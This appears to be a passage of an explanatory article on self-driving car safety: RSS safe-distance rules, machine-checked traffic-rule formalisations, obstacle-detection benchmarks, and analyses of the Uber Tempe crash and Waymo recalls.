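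If both cars brake equally hard and the follower doesn't accelerate, the two braking distances cancel and the formula reduces to *vρ*, so the two-second rule is correct for a driver who responds within two seconds. But if the follower has weaker brakes, the required gap grows faster than the speed. With braking of 4 m/s², the gap is about 38 metres at 15 m/s and 103 metres at twice that speed.

All of these distances follow from the same physics, so the physics can't determine which one is safe. Measurements can show how hard cars can brake and how quickly drivers usually react, but somebody still has to decide how unusual a driver's behaviour can be before the car behind no longer has to allow for it. Choosing values for *ρ*, *a*, *b* and *B* therefore means deciding how much risk people may impose on each other.

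### What the car must do when the gap is too short

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous from the moment the gap falls below *d*. During the response time that follows, the follower may do anything except accelerate at more than *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not set off. The car in front must not brake harder than *B*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this behaviour the proper response.

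A follower that always responds properly never hits the car in front, as long as that car behaves as the distance calculation assumes and doesn't reverse. The proof is by induction. The follower starts from rest in a safe situation. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the proper response leads to a safe gap or a standstill without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time. The self-driving car can do the calculation separately for each vehicle around it and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the computation manageable.

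Cars also need a safe distance sideways, and the calculation is similar. It assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response and then correct, and a small margin must remain between them. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close lengthwise, so the danger begins when one of them drifts, and the proper response is to stop drifting. The calculation uses every point of a vehicle's outline, so it accounts for the delivery van's door if it is already open, but not for the possibility that a closed door will open.

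The whole model formalises five rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.

Under the third rule, for instance, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. The fifth applies when another driver doesn't respond properly. The car must then brake or swerve out of the way if it can, while still responding properly to everyone else.

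When two cars are driving towards each other, the safe distance is the total distance they need to stop. RSS requires the one on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. Suppose the self-driving car is passing the van at 6 m/s when another car comes towards it at 14 m/s. Both respond in 1 second and may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then. If the oncoming car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the self-driving car at 8 m/s², they need 47 and 11 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 58 metres.

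At that distance the two cars avoid a collision, but they may end up nose to nose beside the van with the street blocked. Finishing the pass requires a longer distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately allow a car to make others slow down, because a car that changed lanes only when it would affect nobody else would hold up traffic. On a two-way street with a van in the way, however, the law may give the oncoming driver priority, as it does in Germany, and the car then needs the longer distance.

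### How cautious the assumptions should be

Very cautious values can bring traffic close to a standstill. If the follower assumes that the car in front can stop instantly, it has to treat every moving car as stationary. Even the 103-metre gap reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at 30 m/s carries about 1,000 cars an hour with 103-metre gaps and nearly 2,500 with 39-metre gaps. Other drivers would also keep moving into the longer gap, and the car would have to drop back each time.

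More plausible values allow normal traffic, but the guarantee then depends on everyone behaving as assumed, and a small error in one value can cause a serious crash. Suppose the follower stays exactly 38.75 metres behind the car in front, on the assumption that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s², but the car in front brakes at 10 m/s². If the follower accelerates for a second before braking, as the formula allows, it hits the other car at about 48 km/h.

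Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should choose reasonable values, which could differ between robots and human drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads. This makes the risk public, though it doesn't restore the guarantee. After a crash, investigators can find out which assumption failed and whether it was reasonable, which is much harder if the car learned its following distance from examples.

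Standard 2846 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2022) addresses part of this problem. It defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider when they build a safety model into an automated driving system. The assumptions concern the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, but developers choose the values. If one company assumed that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and another assumed 10 m/s², their cars would keep distances of 39 and 50 metres respectively in the example.

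The 2022 edition is still in force, with an amendment, 2846a, that adds scenarios and types of road user. A May 2026 status report listed the amendment as newly published (IEEE, 2026). The approved draft was already on sale, and the working group planned to issue the formal version that summer. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, came out in April 2025 (IEEE, 2025). IEEE's abstract of the draft guide lists methods for finding suitable values, updating them as a scene develops, and checking them against how the safety model then behaves.

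This division of labour is sensible for engineers, because a value that suits a motorway in summer doesn't suit an icy street. But it differs considerably from what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for. The working group's voting members are eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and government agencies attend only occasionally, as observers. An alternative is to derive the values from a model of a competent human driver, but somebody must still decide how competent that driver should be.

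### A version checked by machine

A formula can also be wrong because of a mistake in the mathematics or the code. Rizaldi and Althoff began to address this in 2015 in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*. They took motorway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, and wrote them in the language of Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They had a legal aim, reasoning that a car couldn't be to blame for a collision if its manufacturer could prove that it always obeyed the rules.

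Two years later, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, applied the method to the German rules on overtaking. They worked in two stages. With the help of legal commentaries and court decisions, they first wrote the rules in temporal logic and left the atoms undefined. In the formulas below, G means "at every moment" and ↔ means "exactly when":

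- G (beginning to overtake ⇒ safe distance to the rear). This stands for the rule that the driver must not endanger anyone following in the left lane.
- G (merging back ↔ safe to return). The driver must go back to the right lane as soon as possible.
- G (finishing overtaking ⇒ safe distance to the rear). The driver must not obstruct the road user being overtaken.

They then defined each atom in terms of positions, speeds and braking, and proved in Isabelle that the definitions worked as intended. Overtaking, for example, begins when the car's outline first touches the lane divider and ends when the car is completely back in its own lane. The program detects this by checking the corners and edges of a rectangle against the lane boundaries.

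Unlike RSS, the safe-distance check by Rizaldi and colleagues assumes that the follower holds its speed during the response. It also covers a case that the RSS proof leaves out, in which the follower has the better brakes. Suppose a car at 30 m/s comes up behind a lorry at 20 m/s that brakes at only 2 m/s², and the car responds after 1 second and brakes at 8 m/s². The car must start at least 23 metres behind the lorry to avoid hitting it while both are still moving. With these figures, the RSS formula would give a safe distance of zero, because it compares only stopping distances, and the lorry needs 100 metres to stop while the car needs about 86. Rizaldi and colleagues proved that their check returns "safe" exactly when the assumed braking would not lead to a collision.

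The proof doesn't cover the choice of what each word means. Rizaldi and colleagues use the same atom for "endangered" and "obstructed", interpreting both as the lack of a safe distance. In their simulated example, the overtaking car drives at 16.7 m/s and the car it overtakes at 11.1 m/s. Both respond in 1 second and brake at 8 m/s². Because the overtaking car is faster, the minimum safe gap behind it is only about 1.4 metres. A driver would probably brake if another car pulled in 1.4 metres ahead, and by their own legal analysis the manoeuvre must not force others to brake. A gap can therefore be long enough to be safe and still obstruct someone.

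The rule about returning "as soon as possible" makes this worse. Taken literally, the formula requires the car to merge the moment the gap reaches 1.4 metres. The simulated car began to return only after 7.3 seconds, when it would have been about 17 metres ahead if it had held its speed, and the program reported that it had broken the rule. The car passed once Rizaldi and colleagues weakened the formula to require only that any merge be safe, but a car that never left the left lane would pass too. They suggest that a logic with time limits could require the car to return within a certain period.

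The atom for a safe distance to the rear is also ambiguous. In the list of atoms, it covers the vehicles behind in all lanes, but its definition applies to the vehicle in the left lane. Under that definition, the rule against obstruction would check the wrong vehicle, since the one being overtaken is in the right lane. Isabelle can't detect this error because it has no information about which vehicle the law is meant to protect.

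Isabelle also generated the monitoring code, which removes one source of programming mistakes. In the example, however, the code used rounded arithmetic instead of the exact numbers in the proofs. That does no harm in a demonstration, but a real monitor would need to bound the rounding error.

### German motorway rules with time limits

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues used a logic of this kind, metric temporal logic, which can attach a time interval to each statement, such as "at some moment in the last three seconds". They drew on the German regulations, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They first wrote each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then turned it into a formula. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle,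 Gressenbuch and Knoll complained that nobody had yet produced a consistent set of machine-readable rules for any one driving environment.

Maierhofer and colleagues' distance rule shows what the intervals are for. If another driver cuts in, the car may suddenly be too close through no fault of its own, and a plain rule would report a violation at once. Their version is, in simplified form,

G (same lane ∧ other vehicle in front ∧ ¬O[0, *t*] (cut-in begins) ⇒ safe distance),

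where O[0, *t*] means "at some moment in the last *t* seconds". The car thus has *t* seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore the gap. The formula doesn't restrict what it does in the meantime, so a car that accelerated towards the intruder and then braked hard would comply if it had restored the gap by the deadline. RSS is stricter here, because it limits the car's behaviour from the moment the danger begins.

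Another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason, which RSS permits as long as the braking is no harder than *B*. Maierhofer and colleagues define it by listing the braking that is acceptable:

- With nothing ahead, the car may brake up to a certain threshold.
- With something ahead, it may brake harder than the thing in front by up to a certain amount.
- If it is too close to a vehicle in front in the same lane, it may brake as necessary.

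All other braking counts as unnecessary. This works well for traffic but less well for unexpected obstacles. If a deer runs onto the motorway and stops, the car has to brake much harder than the deer does, and the deer isn't a vehicle, so read literally, the rule would forbid an emergency stop. An exception for avoiding collisions with anything other than a vehicle would fix this, but the programmer would then have to define what is worth braking for, which presumably excludes an empty plastic bag.

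The rule on impeding traffic is the closest this work comes to defining "obstruction". The car must not drive so slowly that it holds up the flow, unless there is a slow vehicle ahead of it. If the road ahead is clear, the car should drive at the highest speed allowed or the speed recommended for that type of road. A companion rule sets the upper limit as the lowest of several speeds, including the posted limit, the limit for the type of vehicle and the speed at which the car can avoid whatever may lie beyond its field of view. In fog, this last speed falls, so the car may slow down. Together, the two rules define a range of acceptable speeds, so "too fast" and "too slow" don't need to be judged separately. However, the formula's only exception for going slower is another slow vehicle, so a driver who crawls along because his load has come loose would break the rule.

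Maierhofer and colleagues ran their rules on recorded data from more than 2,500 vehicles. The test shows that monitors of this kind can process real motorway traffic, but not that the thresholds are right. The monitor reports a violation whenever a recorded driver follows at less than the calculated distance, whether the driving is dangerous or the formula is too strict. To tell which, somebody has to look at the recording and judge the driving.

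Motorways are also the easiest place to start, since they have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. A later paper, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extended the approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

### Hidden pedestrians and the question of blame

The following-distance formula doesn't cover the man who may step out from behind the delivery van. For pedestrians in view, RSS uses the same calculation with different values. With a half-second response time and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², someone standing in a residential street has a safety zone of 50 centimetres. For someone running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give about 15 metres, but the formula with the same values gives about 5, so their figure looks like a mistake.

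RSS lets the car assume that people and vehicles out of sight keep within certain speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority. The car may assume, for example, that a child behind a parked car won't dash out. Ideally it would assume the worst, but then it could never pull out of a side road, because another car could always be coming from behind the next building fast enough to hit it.

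How fast the car can pass the van depends on this assumption. Suppose the man steps out when the car is 3 metres away. With a half-second response and braking of 8 m/s², a car at 10 km/h stops in about 1.9 metres, while one at 20 km/h needs about 4.7 and hits him. So 20 km/h is acceptable if the car may assume that he will look first, but not if it has to allow for a man who can't see over his boxes.

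A fair criticism of RSS is that it models responsibility rather than safety. In one of its examples, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. If he walks out when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible under RSS, so it may approach at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". Many human drivers would slow down if he looked distracted or drunk. The law may also assign blame differently, as Dutch liability law usually would.

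Part of the reply is the fifth rule, which requires the car to avoid, if it can, an accident that somebody else is causing. That helps a good deal once the pedestrian is in the road, but it doesn't make the car slow down beforehand, when that would have been most useful. The rest of the reply is that a car that guarded against every possible mistake would hardly move. This is true, and it supports choosing assumptions somewhere between the two extremes, but it doesn't show which ones to choose.

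Under the model, sometimes nobody is to blame for a crash. For example, a car is following another at a safe distance when the one in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle, which the following car hits. The following car was entitled to assume that the driver in front was keeping a safe distance. That driver wasn't, but he didn't hit anything. To avoid such crashes, the following car would have to keep its full stopping distance from every vehicle ahead. At 30 m/s, that is 45 metres, even with braking of 10 m/s² and no allowance for response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this requirement because drivers on motorways commonly keep much less distance.

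### Duties that a car cannot meet

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, examined the RSS rules as statements of duty. Rizaldi and Althoff had decided against deontic logic because they wanted a specification to check cars against, and temporal logic is enough for that. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that temporal logic isn't enough for working out what a car should do after it has violated a duty. In the logic they use, each action keeps some futures possible and rules out others, and each future has a value. A car ought to bring about an outcome if all of its best available actions guarantee that outcome.

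In this logic, the rule against hitting anyone from behind becomes a duty to ensure that no such collision happens. But a car may end up, through no fault of its own, in a position where every action leads to a collision, and then no controller can fulfil that duty. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace it with a weaker duty to refrain from deliberately ensuring a collision. An agent deliberately ensures an outcome only if the outcome was avoidable, so the duty disappears when the collision is unavoidable. They leave it to test engineers to find out how the car got into that position.

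The repair seems to weaken the duty too much. An action "ensures" a collision only if every future it leaves open contains one, so an action that leads to a crash in nine futures out of ten still counts as refraining. The distance formula doesn't have this weakness, since it requires the car to act before the outcome is in doubt. It also avoids the original problem to some extent, because the proper response, such as braking at a certain rate, is something the car can always attempt, even when it can't prevent the crash.

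The rule about right of way caused similar trouble. It was written as a duty not to proceed unless everyone else has given way. A car sliding into a junction on a wet road can't stop, so it can fulfil this duty only by making everyone else give way, which is absurd. The rule also allows every driver at a junction to wait for the others forever, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added a duty for the drivers as a group to give somebody the right of way.

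They left out the rules about limited visibility and avoidable accidents as "too vague for formalization". That is fair for the one-sentence versions, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define both rules mathematically. Like the rest of the model, the definition for limited visibility is incomplete until somebody chooses its values, in this case the speeds at which hidden road users may reasonably be moving.

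Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's other main criticism is that RSS calculates the safe distance separately for each pair of vehicles. A car that repeatedly brakes for no reason may keep a safe distance from every other vehicle and still cause the two cars behind it to collide. Under RSS, the braking car isn't responsible, because it wasn't involved in the collision. In the deontic logic, however, choosing not to refrain from something amounts to doing it, so the braking car helped cause the accident.

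Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could answer that the crash happens only if somebody fails to respond properly, and that considering all the vehicles together would take much more computing and need a different kind of proof. The first point is correct but not very reassuring on roads where many people follow too closely. A developer can address needless braking by adding a rule like the one from Maierhofer and colleagues, without changing the distance formula. A sudden move across two lanes that startles another driver into hitting a third car is harder to deal with, because the developer would have to predict how startled people react.

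## Deciding which objects in the road are obstacles

A car can apply a safe-distance formula only once it has identified something to keep its distance from. In traffic that is usually another vehicle, which the car recognises fairly easily. With a mattress, a sagging chain or a sheet of water, the car must first work out whether to avoid it at all, so it needs a test for obstacles that it can run on camera images and laser points. The legal meaning of "obstruction" matters little here, but mistakes can be serious. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, showing that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths each year between 2011 and 2014.

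### Four working definitions

The simplest test is whether an object belongs to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train a network on images in which people have marked objects such as cars, pedestrians and bicycles, and the self-driving car avoids whatever the network puts in one of those classes. Many research networks learn from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 classes for evaluation. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, point out that such a network can't classify an object as none of the classes it knows, and tends to be overconfident about objects it has never seen. It might label a sofa in the road as a car, which does little harm because the self-driving car would still avoid it, but if it labels the sofa as part of the road, the self-driving car could drive into it.

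Under a geometric definition, an obstacle is anything that sticks up from the road, whatever it is. The software finds obstacles by fitting a surface to the road and removing that surface from the laser scanner's points. This detects the sofa, but it also flags an empty bag, and it misses deep water and open manholes because they don't stick up. Low objects are also difficult to detect. Nekrasov and colleagues found that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings, give noisy results and miss many smaller objects. In their own recordings, debris was typically less than a metre high and returned fewer than 50 laser points on average.

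Another approach is to define the drivable area and treat everything outside it as an obstacle. A neural network can mark the free road in each image, or a stored map can supply the edges. In principle this covers holes as well as objects, but "drivable" then becomes the hard term to define. If the map puts the edge of the road in the wrong place, a pole can fall inside the drivable area.

Scoring objects by the damage a collision would do comes closest to what drivers care about, because the car can then roll over a bag but brake for a brick. However, the software has to estimate weight and hardness from appearance. Designers also have to specify whose damage counts, because a car that considers only damage to itself will drive over fire hoses.

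The table applies the four definitions to some things a car might meet.

| Thing | On a typical class list? | Above the road surface? | Outside the drivable area? | Damage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bag | No | Yes | Yes, if every object counts | Low |
| Tree stump | No | Yes | Yes | High |
| Chain across an entrance | No | Yes, but it returns few laser points | Only if the software treats the way as closed | Uncertain |
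| Deep water | No | No | Only if the software can tell it from a wet road | High, if the depth is known |
| Fire hose | No | Yes, just | Yes, if every object counts | Low for the car |

None of the definitions gives the right answer in every row, so developers combine them. They then need a rule for what to do when the definitions disagree.

### What annotators count as an obstacle

Measuring how well software finds obstacles requires test images in which people have marked the obstacles, and the instructions those people follow are also a definition of "obstacle". SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark by Chan and colleagues, has two sets of images with different definitions.

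The anomaly track has 100 images containing 26 types of unusual object, such as animals and unknown vehicles. An anomaly is anything that doesn't fit one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, wherever it is in the image. Annotators use a third label, void, for things the evaluation ignores. *Segment Me If You Can*, a short summary of the benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues, gives an example in which a carriage and the horses pulling it are the anomaly, while the parasols and a chair in the background are void.

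This definition depends on what the network has already learned rather than on how dangerous an object is. It is also unclear in borderline cases, such as whether an annotator should count a rickshaw as a kind of car. An older dataset, LostAndFound, oddly labels children and bicycles as anomalies but not adults. A program that correctly recognised a child as a person could therefore lose marks for failing to report an anomaly.

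Chan and colleagues added the obstacle track partly to avoid such problems. It has 327 images, and the task is to separate drivable from non-drivable parts of the road. Every object that is "visually enclosed in the drivable area" is an obstacle, whatever its class, and everything beyond the road is labelled void. The objects include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

This definition is better for driving, but it has gaps. A closed gate across the whole road isn't enclosed by drivable road, so the policy, read literally, doesn't cover it. Annotators also mark as drivable any part of the road that merely looks different. That is right for patches of new tar, but an annotator who followed the rule literally would also mark a flooded dip as drivable. A stuffed toy gets the same label as a tree stump, although most drivers would much rather hit the toy.

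The definition also covers obstacles that the test images leave out. Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that would count as anomalies too, so the track doesn't measure whether a program detects a parked van or a utility pole in the road.

For their laser-scanner benchmark, Nekrasov and colleagues define anomalies as objects that may endanger the self-driving car and its passengers, especially objects on the driving surface that are absent from the training data. The definition covers danger only to the car and the people in it, so a wallet or an injured hedgehog would not qualify. They drove past buckets, chairs, a computer monitor and a surfboard, most of which they had put on quiet roads themselves, with spotters watching for traffic. They told annotators to leave doubtful points unlabelled, and the evaluation ignores those points. Parking meters, utility boxes and lamps also go unlabelled,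 because they appear in the training data but the networks learn no class for them.

Leaving out doubtful cases makes scores easier to compare, since a program shouldn't lose marks where the annotators couldn't decide. But a car on the road has to handle those cases too, so the scores are for an easier task than the car faces.

### How well the best methods do

The usual measure is average precision. The program scores every pixel for how likely it is to belong to an obstacle, and the evaluators flag the pixels that score above a threshold. They lower the threshold in steps and calculate at each step what share of the flagged pixels belong to obstacles. The average over all steps is 100 for a perfect program. On the obstacle track, where obstacles cover about 0.3 per cent of the evaluated pixels, guessing would score about 0.3.

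Another measure, the false alarm rate, is the share of ordinary pixels that the program flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels. The table combines results from 2021 with later ones collected in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026). All figures are percentages.

| Method | Anomaly track: average precision | Anomaly track: false alarms | Obstacle track: average precision | Obstacle track: false alarms |
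|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, 2021 | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Best method in 2021 | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| MultiShiftSeg, 2024 | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
| OoDDINO, 2025 | 85.6 | 7.7 | 94.5 | 0.05 |
| UEM, 2025 | 95.6 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 0.10 |
| LARAD, 2026 | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

Mu and colleagues compare eleven methods, and LARAD has the highest average precision on the anomaly track but not on the obstacle track. Some methods now do well without retraining the underlying network. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that scores 92.8 on the anomaly track.

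These are large improvements, but the scores are averages over pixels, and a car has to avoid whole objects. The best method of 2021 averaged 85.1 on the obstacle track, yet it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles when an obstacle counted as found only if the method overlapped it by more than half. Small objects contribute few pixels, so a program can miss many of them and still score high. Mu and colleagues report only pixel scores for this benchmark, so their comparison doesn't show how many obstacles the newer methods miss.

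Even a false alarm rate of 0.07 per cent isn't negligible. In an image of two million pixels, about 39 per cent of them clear road, it comes to roughly 550 pixels. The benchmark's standard procedure discards predicted obstacles smaller than 50 pixels, so these could still form up to ten false obstacles, although many of the pixels are probably just at the edges of real ones.

LARAD also takes context into account. A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside and hazardous in the lane, but a program that looks for unfamiliar textures is unlikely to flag it in either place. Mu and colleagues therefore cut ordinary objects out of Cityscapes scenes and pasted them onto the road, which gave them over 6,000 training images in which only the object's position was wrong. Adding these images raised average precision on another benchmark from 92.1 to 94.1. The method still raises false alarms for unfamiliar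 layouts, such as distant mountains. It is also weaker on very small, isolated objects, scoring 77.8 on a test set with many of them, against 93.6 for a rival method.

Methods that use laser scanners need more improvement. On the hidden test set of Nekrasov and colleagues' benchmark, the best earlier method had an average precision of about 5 per cent. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) raised this to 61 per cent, partly by training on artificially deformed shapes instead of a fixed set of odd objects. However, the method's recall for whole objects was only about 26 per cent, so it missed roughly three in four by the benchmark's measure.

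That evaluation covers objects within 50 metres. With a response time of 1 second and braking of 8 m/s², a car travelling at about 77 km/h needs the full 50 metres to stop, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a system performs at motorway speeds. Chan and colleagues also warn against treating their benchmark as a safety guarantee, because no collection of this size comes close to representing every possible anomaly.

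### A pedestrian who kept changing class

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The failure was therefore in how the software interpreted the detection.

The software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or, if unknown, "other". An object's class largely determined its predicted path. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane. It treated an "other" object as static, and didn't count it as a possible obstacle unless the object was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

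| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane, or static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

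Each class in the table is understandable on its own, since a person pushing a bicycle looks somewhat like a bicycle. But each time the class changed, the system discarded the evidence that the woman was moving steadily across the road. When the class briefly stayed the same, the system still predicted her path incorrectly, because bicycles normally travel along lanes and she was crossing them.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round the woman. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company was worried about false alarms. After that second, avoiding her would have needed harder braking than the software's limit of 7 m/s². Uber hadn't designed it to brake fully just to soften a collision, so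 it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 47 metres from the woman 2.5 seconds before impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop within its own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. It could still just have stopped, but the software had classed her as a bicycle that would stay in the next lane.

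The post *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, on a system-safety mailing list, says that Uber's system lacked a rule for recognizing when an object is moving so that the car will hit it, whatever the object is. Such a rule needs the object's position and velocity but not its class. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, came closer to following such a rule, though it also classified what it detected. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of the woman's path, it avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance.

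Classification was only part of the cause. The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision.

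### A utility pole with a low damage score

A damage score failed in a more ordinary setting. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it drove into a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and maps of 672 vehicles, and described the defect in a filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a collision could occur when four things were true at once:

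- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Two definitions of an obstacle failed here. The map should have put the pole outside the drivable area, and the damage score should have identified it as an obstacle when the map didn't. The last condition is the most worrying because it means the car could miss a pole only because it was avoiding something beside it. Such a fault can stay hidden for a long time, since many poles have kerbs, bins or parked cars nearby.

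Waymo listed the cause as "NR" (not reported), so the filing doesn't explain why a heavy wooden pole scored low. According to Waymo, as reported by the trade publication The Robot Report, the update corrects an error in how the software assigned the score. Waymo installed the new software between 29 May and 3 June. It also added the missing road edges to the map, and the whole fleet was using the updated map by 6 June. Fixing both the software and the map was sensible, because if Waymo had corrected only the map, the car would still have depended on mapmakers finding every such pole.

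### Gates and chains

The recall over gates and chains involved more collisions, though again no injuries. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the agency cited seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo then reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles.

Waymo said the reason was how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", and again left the cause field unreported. If the scanner barely registers a thin chain, the car needs better detection, but if the software detects the chain and rates it as harmless, somebody has to change the rating.

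A chain across the road is a difficult case for most definitions. There is free space above and below it, the road continues on the other side, and the chain weighs little compared with a car. People stop mainly because they know it is fixed at both ends and that somebody put it there to close the road. Even if the car could snap the chain without damage, it shouldn't drive through.

The remedy was a software version that Waymo released on 7 November 2024 and had installed throughout the fleet by 26 December. Waymo said it "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The last reported collision happened during the installation period, and the filing doesn't include the software version that car was running.

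### Floodwater and traffic cones

Two recalls in 2026 involve things that the car can detect but still misjudge. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping for a "potentially untraversable flooded lane" on faster roads. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) wrote that the software may allow the car to slow and then drive into standing water.

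In effect, the software had returned "undecided" and then chosen the wrong response. Slowing down is a good response to a shallow puddle or to doubt that will clear up as the car gets closer. But a camera may show no more about the depth of muddy water from 5 metres than from 50, so the car should stop or turn back unless it has another way to find out. As an interim remedy for the 3,791 vehicles, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when flood risk was higher. This makes the problem rarer but doesn't give the car a better test for deep water. In May 2026, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

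The other recall, of 3,871 vehicles, followed incidents at motorway roadworks. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and entered the construction zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

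A human driver sees a row of cones as one barrier. A definition that examines objects one at a time can't represent this, however accurately the car detects them. It treats the gaps between cones as free road, so a car that drives through the row without touching a cone has avoided every obstacle. Mu and colleagues' training images have the same limitation, because their cones are pasted onto roads at random, while workers place cones in a lane to show where drivers may not go. Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it may be in one.

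### When a bag is worth braking for

The recalls mostly involved objects the car should have avoided regardless of traffic. For lighter debris, whether the car should avoid it can depend on what else is on the road. The following example uses invented figures on a single scale that combines injury, damage and delay.

A bag is lying in the car's lane. There is a 2 per cent chance that it hides something solid, and hitting that would cost 100. Driving over an empty bag costs nothing, so the expected cost of driving on is

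0.02 × 100 = 2.

On an empty road, braking costs 0.1 for the delay and discomfort, and the car should brake. Now suppose that a lorry is close behind. If the car brakes, there is a 5 per cent chance that the lorry runs into it, in a crash costing 60. The expected cost of braking is then

0.05 × 60 = 3,

even without the 0.1 for delay, and the car should drive over the bag.

If *p* is the chance of something solid, *C* the harm from hitting it and *B* the harm from braking, the car should brake when *p* > *B*/*C*. This threshold is 0.1 per cent on the empty road and 3 per cent with the lorry behind the car. The bag's 2 per cent falls between them, so no label based on the bag alone can be right in both cases. If an obstacle is something the car should not drive over, the bag is an obstacle on the empty road but not when the lorry is behind the car.

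It is therefore better for the perception system to pass the 2 per cent probability and the likely harm to the planner than to classify the bag as simply an obstacle or not. The planner can then compare them with the disadvantages of braking. For a utility pole this makes no difference, because the probability and the harm are both so high that any reasonable planner would avoid it.

The planner usually has more than two options. Suppose that gentle braking slows the car enough to reduce the cost of hitting something solid to 40, and reduces the chance of a crash with the lorry to 1 per cent. The expected cost is then 0.02 × 40 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.4, which is lower than for driving on or braking hard. Looking again can also help. If the car could find out what was in the bag before it had to act, it would brake only in the 2 per cent of cases where that was necessary, at an expected cost of 0.02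 × 3 = 0.06. In practice the car keeps moving while it looks, which leaves less distance for braking, so any braking has to be harder.

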